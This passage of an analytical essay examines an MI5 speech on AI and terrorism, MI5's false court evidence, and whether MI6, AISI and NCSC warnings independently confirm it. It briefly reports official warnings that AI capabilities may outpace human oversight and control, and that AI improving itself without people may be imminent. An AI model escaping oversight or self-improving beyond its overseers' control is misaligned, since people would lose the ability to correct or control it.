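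On 3 November, three weeks after the AI speech, the High Court decided that contempt proceedings against MI5, its director general or any officer would not be in the public interest. It said the police could still pass evidence of other offences to prosecutors. In *Spies and judges*, the legal commentator David Allen Green called the decision "remarkable and depressing" and doubted that any prosecution would follow. The judges said a fine would divert money from fighting terrorism. Green replied that courts routinely fine water companies, even though the companies could have spent that money on preventing pollution.

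Green has a point about equal treatment, though fining MI5 would mostly move public money from one part of the state to another. Proceedings against individuals would have been a stronger deterrent. But Green accepted that the court could not simply adopt Goldring's disputed findings and would have had to decide the facts itself.

### From court evidence to threat warnings

The false evidence in the Beth case was about something one of MI5's own officers had said, and the truth was embarrassing. Another report, in 2025, found that MI5 had protected a spy inside the Irish Republican Army whom police wanted for murder, and had suppressed the truth about him for decades. In both cases MI5 hid facts about an informant, which doesn't show that it exaggerates threats. Giving a false account of a conversation is a different kind of error from making a bad forecast, and MI5 may still describe its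 enemies accurately even if it conceals its own failings.

However, some of the weaknesses could affect both. McCallum can't read every file, so a speech, like a witness statement, relies on what staff record and pass upwards. Goldring found that lawyers assumed the people supplying information for MI5's court statements understood their duty to be candid. Claims that rest on MI5's own files, such as "We've caught terrorists seeking to exploit AI", are most exposed to this problem. The warning about biological weapons is less exposed because it rests more on the work of scientists outside MI5, some of it published.

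A speech also gets less scrutiny than court evidence, because nobody cross-examines McCallum and no opposing lawyer can demand the documents. In Beth's case, MI5 faced judges, security-cleared barristers and a watchdog, and its account still stood until the BBC publicly disproved it. Sir Brian Leveson, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, said, "Failings of candour undermine the entire basis of oversight and accountability".

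The tribunal proposed "unannounced inspections" to test whether public bodies are telling the truth, according to the Centre for Women’s Justice's *CWJ response to Investigatory Powers Tribunal’s judgment on MI5’s false evidence* (2025). The centre's lawyers represented Beth. An inspector could check the AI claims the same way, by picking some of the cases behind McCallum's sentence and reading the files. This would show whether the cases exist and what the suspects did with AI, but not whether a forecast about biological weapons was right.

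### Do other services' warnings confirm it?

The speech that Metreweli, the head of MI6, gave in Qatar on 5 December is the closest match to McCallum's warning and also covered biological weapons. ABC News' *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes her as saying that MI6 has an "unusual and privileged view" of AI, partly because "we're with the labs".

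This suggests that MI6 learns about AI partly from the companies that make it. AISI tests the same companies' models, and its experts contribute to MI5's new centre. If MI5, MI6 and AISI all rely on the same tests and conversations, their agreement adds little to what the companies and AISI already think. The companies also have mixed motives, because describing a product as dangerous can make it sound powerful. Industry figures have themselves given warnings that Al-Monitor's *UK spy chief urges collective action over AI 'peril'* (2026), an AFP report, calls "apocalyptic".

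The wording of Metreweli's speech also suggests a shared source. She said governments must ensure that "AI capabilities don't surge beyond our ability to oversee or control them". Six days earlier, AISI had warned in a letter to Burnham of capabilities advancing "faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The wording is so similar that she or her speechwriter had probably seen the letter or a briefing based on it.

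But Metreweli left out AISI's caveat that it was "highly uncertain" whether AI would come to improve itself without people, and called recursive self-improvement "imminent". She may have had newer information or a looser definition in mind. Without knowing which, outsiders shouldn't count her speech as a second, more confident finding. She was also promoting the global agreement that Burnham wants from the G20.

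MI6 could still have evidence of its own that did not come from an AI company. For example, an agent in a foreign laboratory might know that a government was using AI in a weapons programme. In the remarks that the Associated Press reported, Metreweli described risks that MI6 was "tracking" but did not mention such a case.

The NCSC's forecast for 2028, which RUSI reported, is easier to test than either speech because it gives a date, a rough probability and a type of target. A single forecast can fail through bad luck, but after ten or twenty, outsiders could see whether events the NCSC calls likely usually happen. McCallum gave no date or probability for biological misuse, so he would not be proved wrong however many years passed without it.

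Outsiders could also compare MI5's warning with the annual threat assessment that American intelligence agencies publish. It would be a better check than a second British speech, because the agencies answer to a different government and have some sources that Britain lacks. But it would not be fully independent, because Britain and the United States share a great deal of intelligence and most of the leading AI companies are American. Agreement between the two countries would count for most if each described cases its own investigators had found.

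Researchers outside government can check the warning more independently, though they can't see intelligence. Filippa Lentzos, for example, reached a different view from McCallum's about who would gain most from using AI to make biological weapons.

### What critics thought was missing

Pandith welcomed the new centre but wanted McCallum to say more about young people as well as algorithms. He mentioned that right-wing terrorism "continues to skew young", but she thought this understated the problem. In her view, governments have done too little in the 25 years since the September 11 attacks to understand how children and adolescents become radicalised. She wants programmes designed for different age groups, since what helps a 13-year-old resist extremism may not help an adult.

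She also pointed out that the speech never used the word "hate". Hate crimes in England and Wales rose by 7% in the year to March 2026, and religious hate crimes rose by 15% against Muslims and 10% against Jewish people. Some of the increase may be because more victims reported crimes. McCallum had a reason to leave hate crime out, since most of it is a matter for the police, but the omission is odd given his concern about hostility "tipping into terrorist intent".

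Adler was more sceptical about the speech, writing that it "read like the script of a spy movie". He also thought McCallum had left out one reason MI5 succeeds against far-right plots, which is that most of them take place online, where officers can stop them early. If so, a high number of disrupted plots reflects how visible the plotters are as much as how dangerous they are. AI could make plotters harder to detect if they turn to models on their own computers instead of to one another.

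The headline of Adler's article called MI5 "woefully underprepared" for the next foreign terror threat. This is different from accusing MI5 of exaggeration, since McCallum could be right about the danger even if his service is unready for it. Outsiders would struggle to judge MI5's readiness because it has not disclosed even the size or budget of its AI centre.
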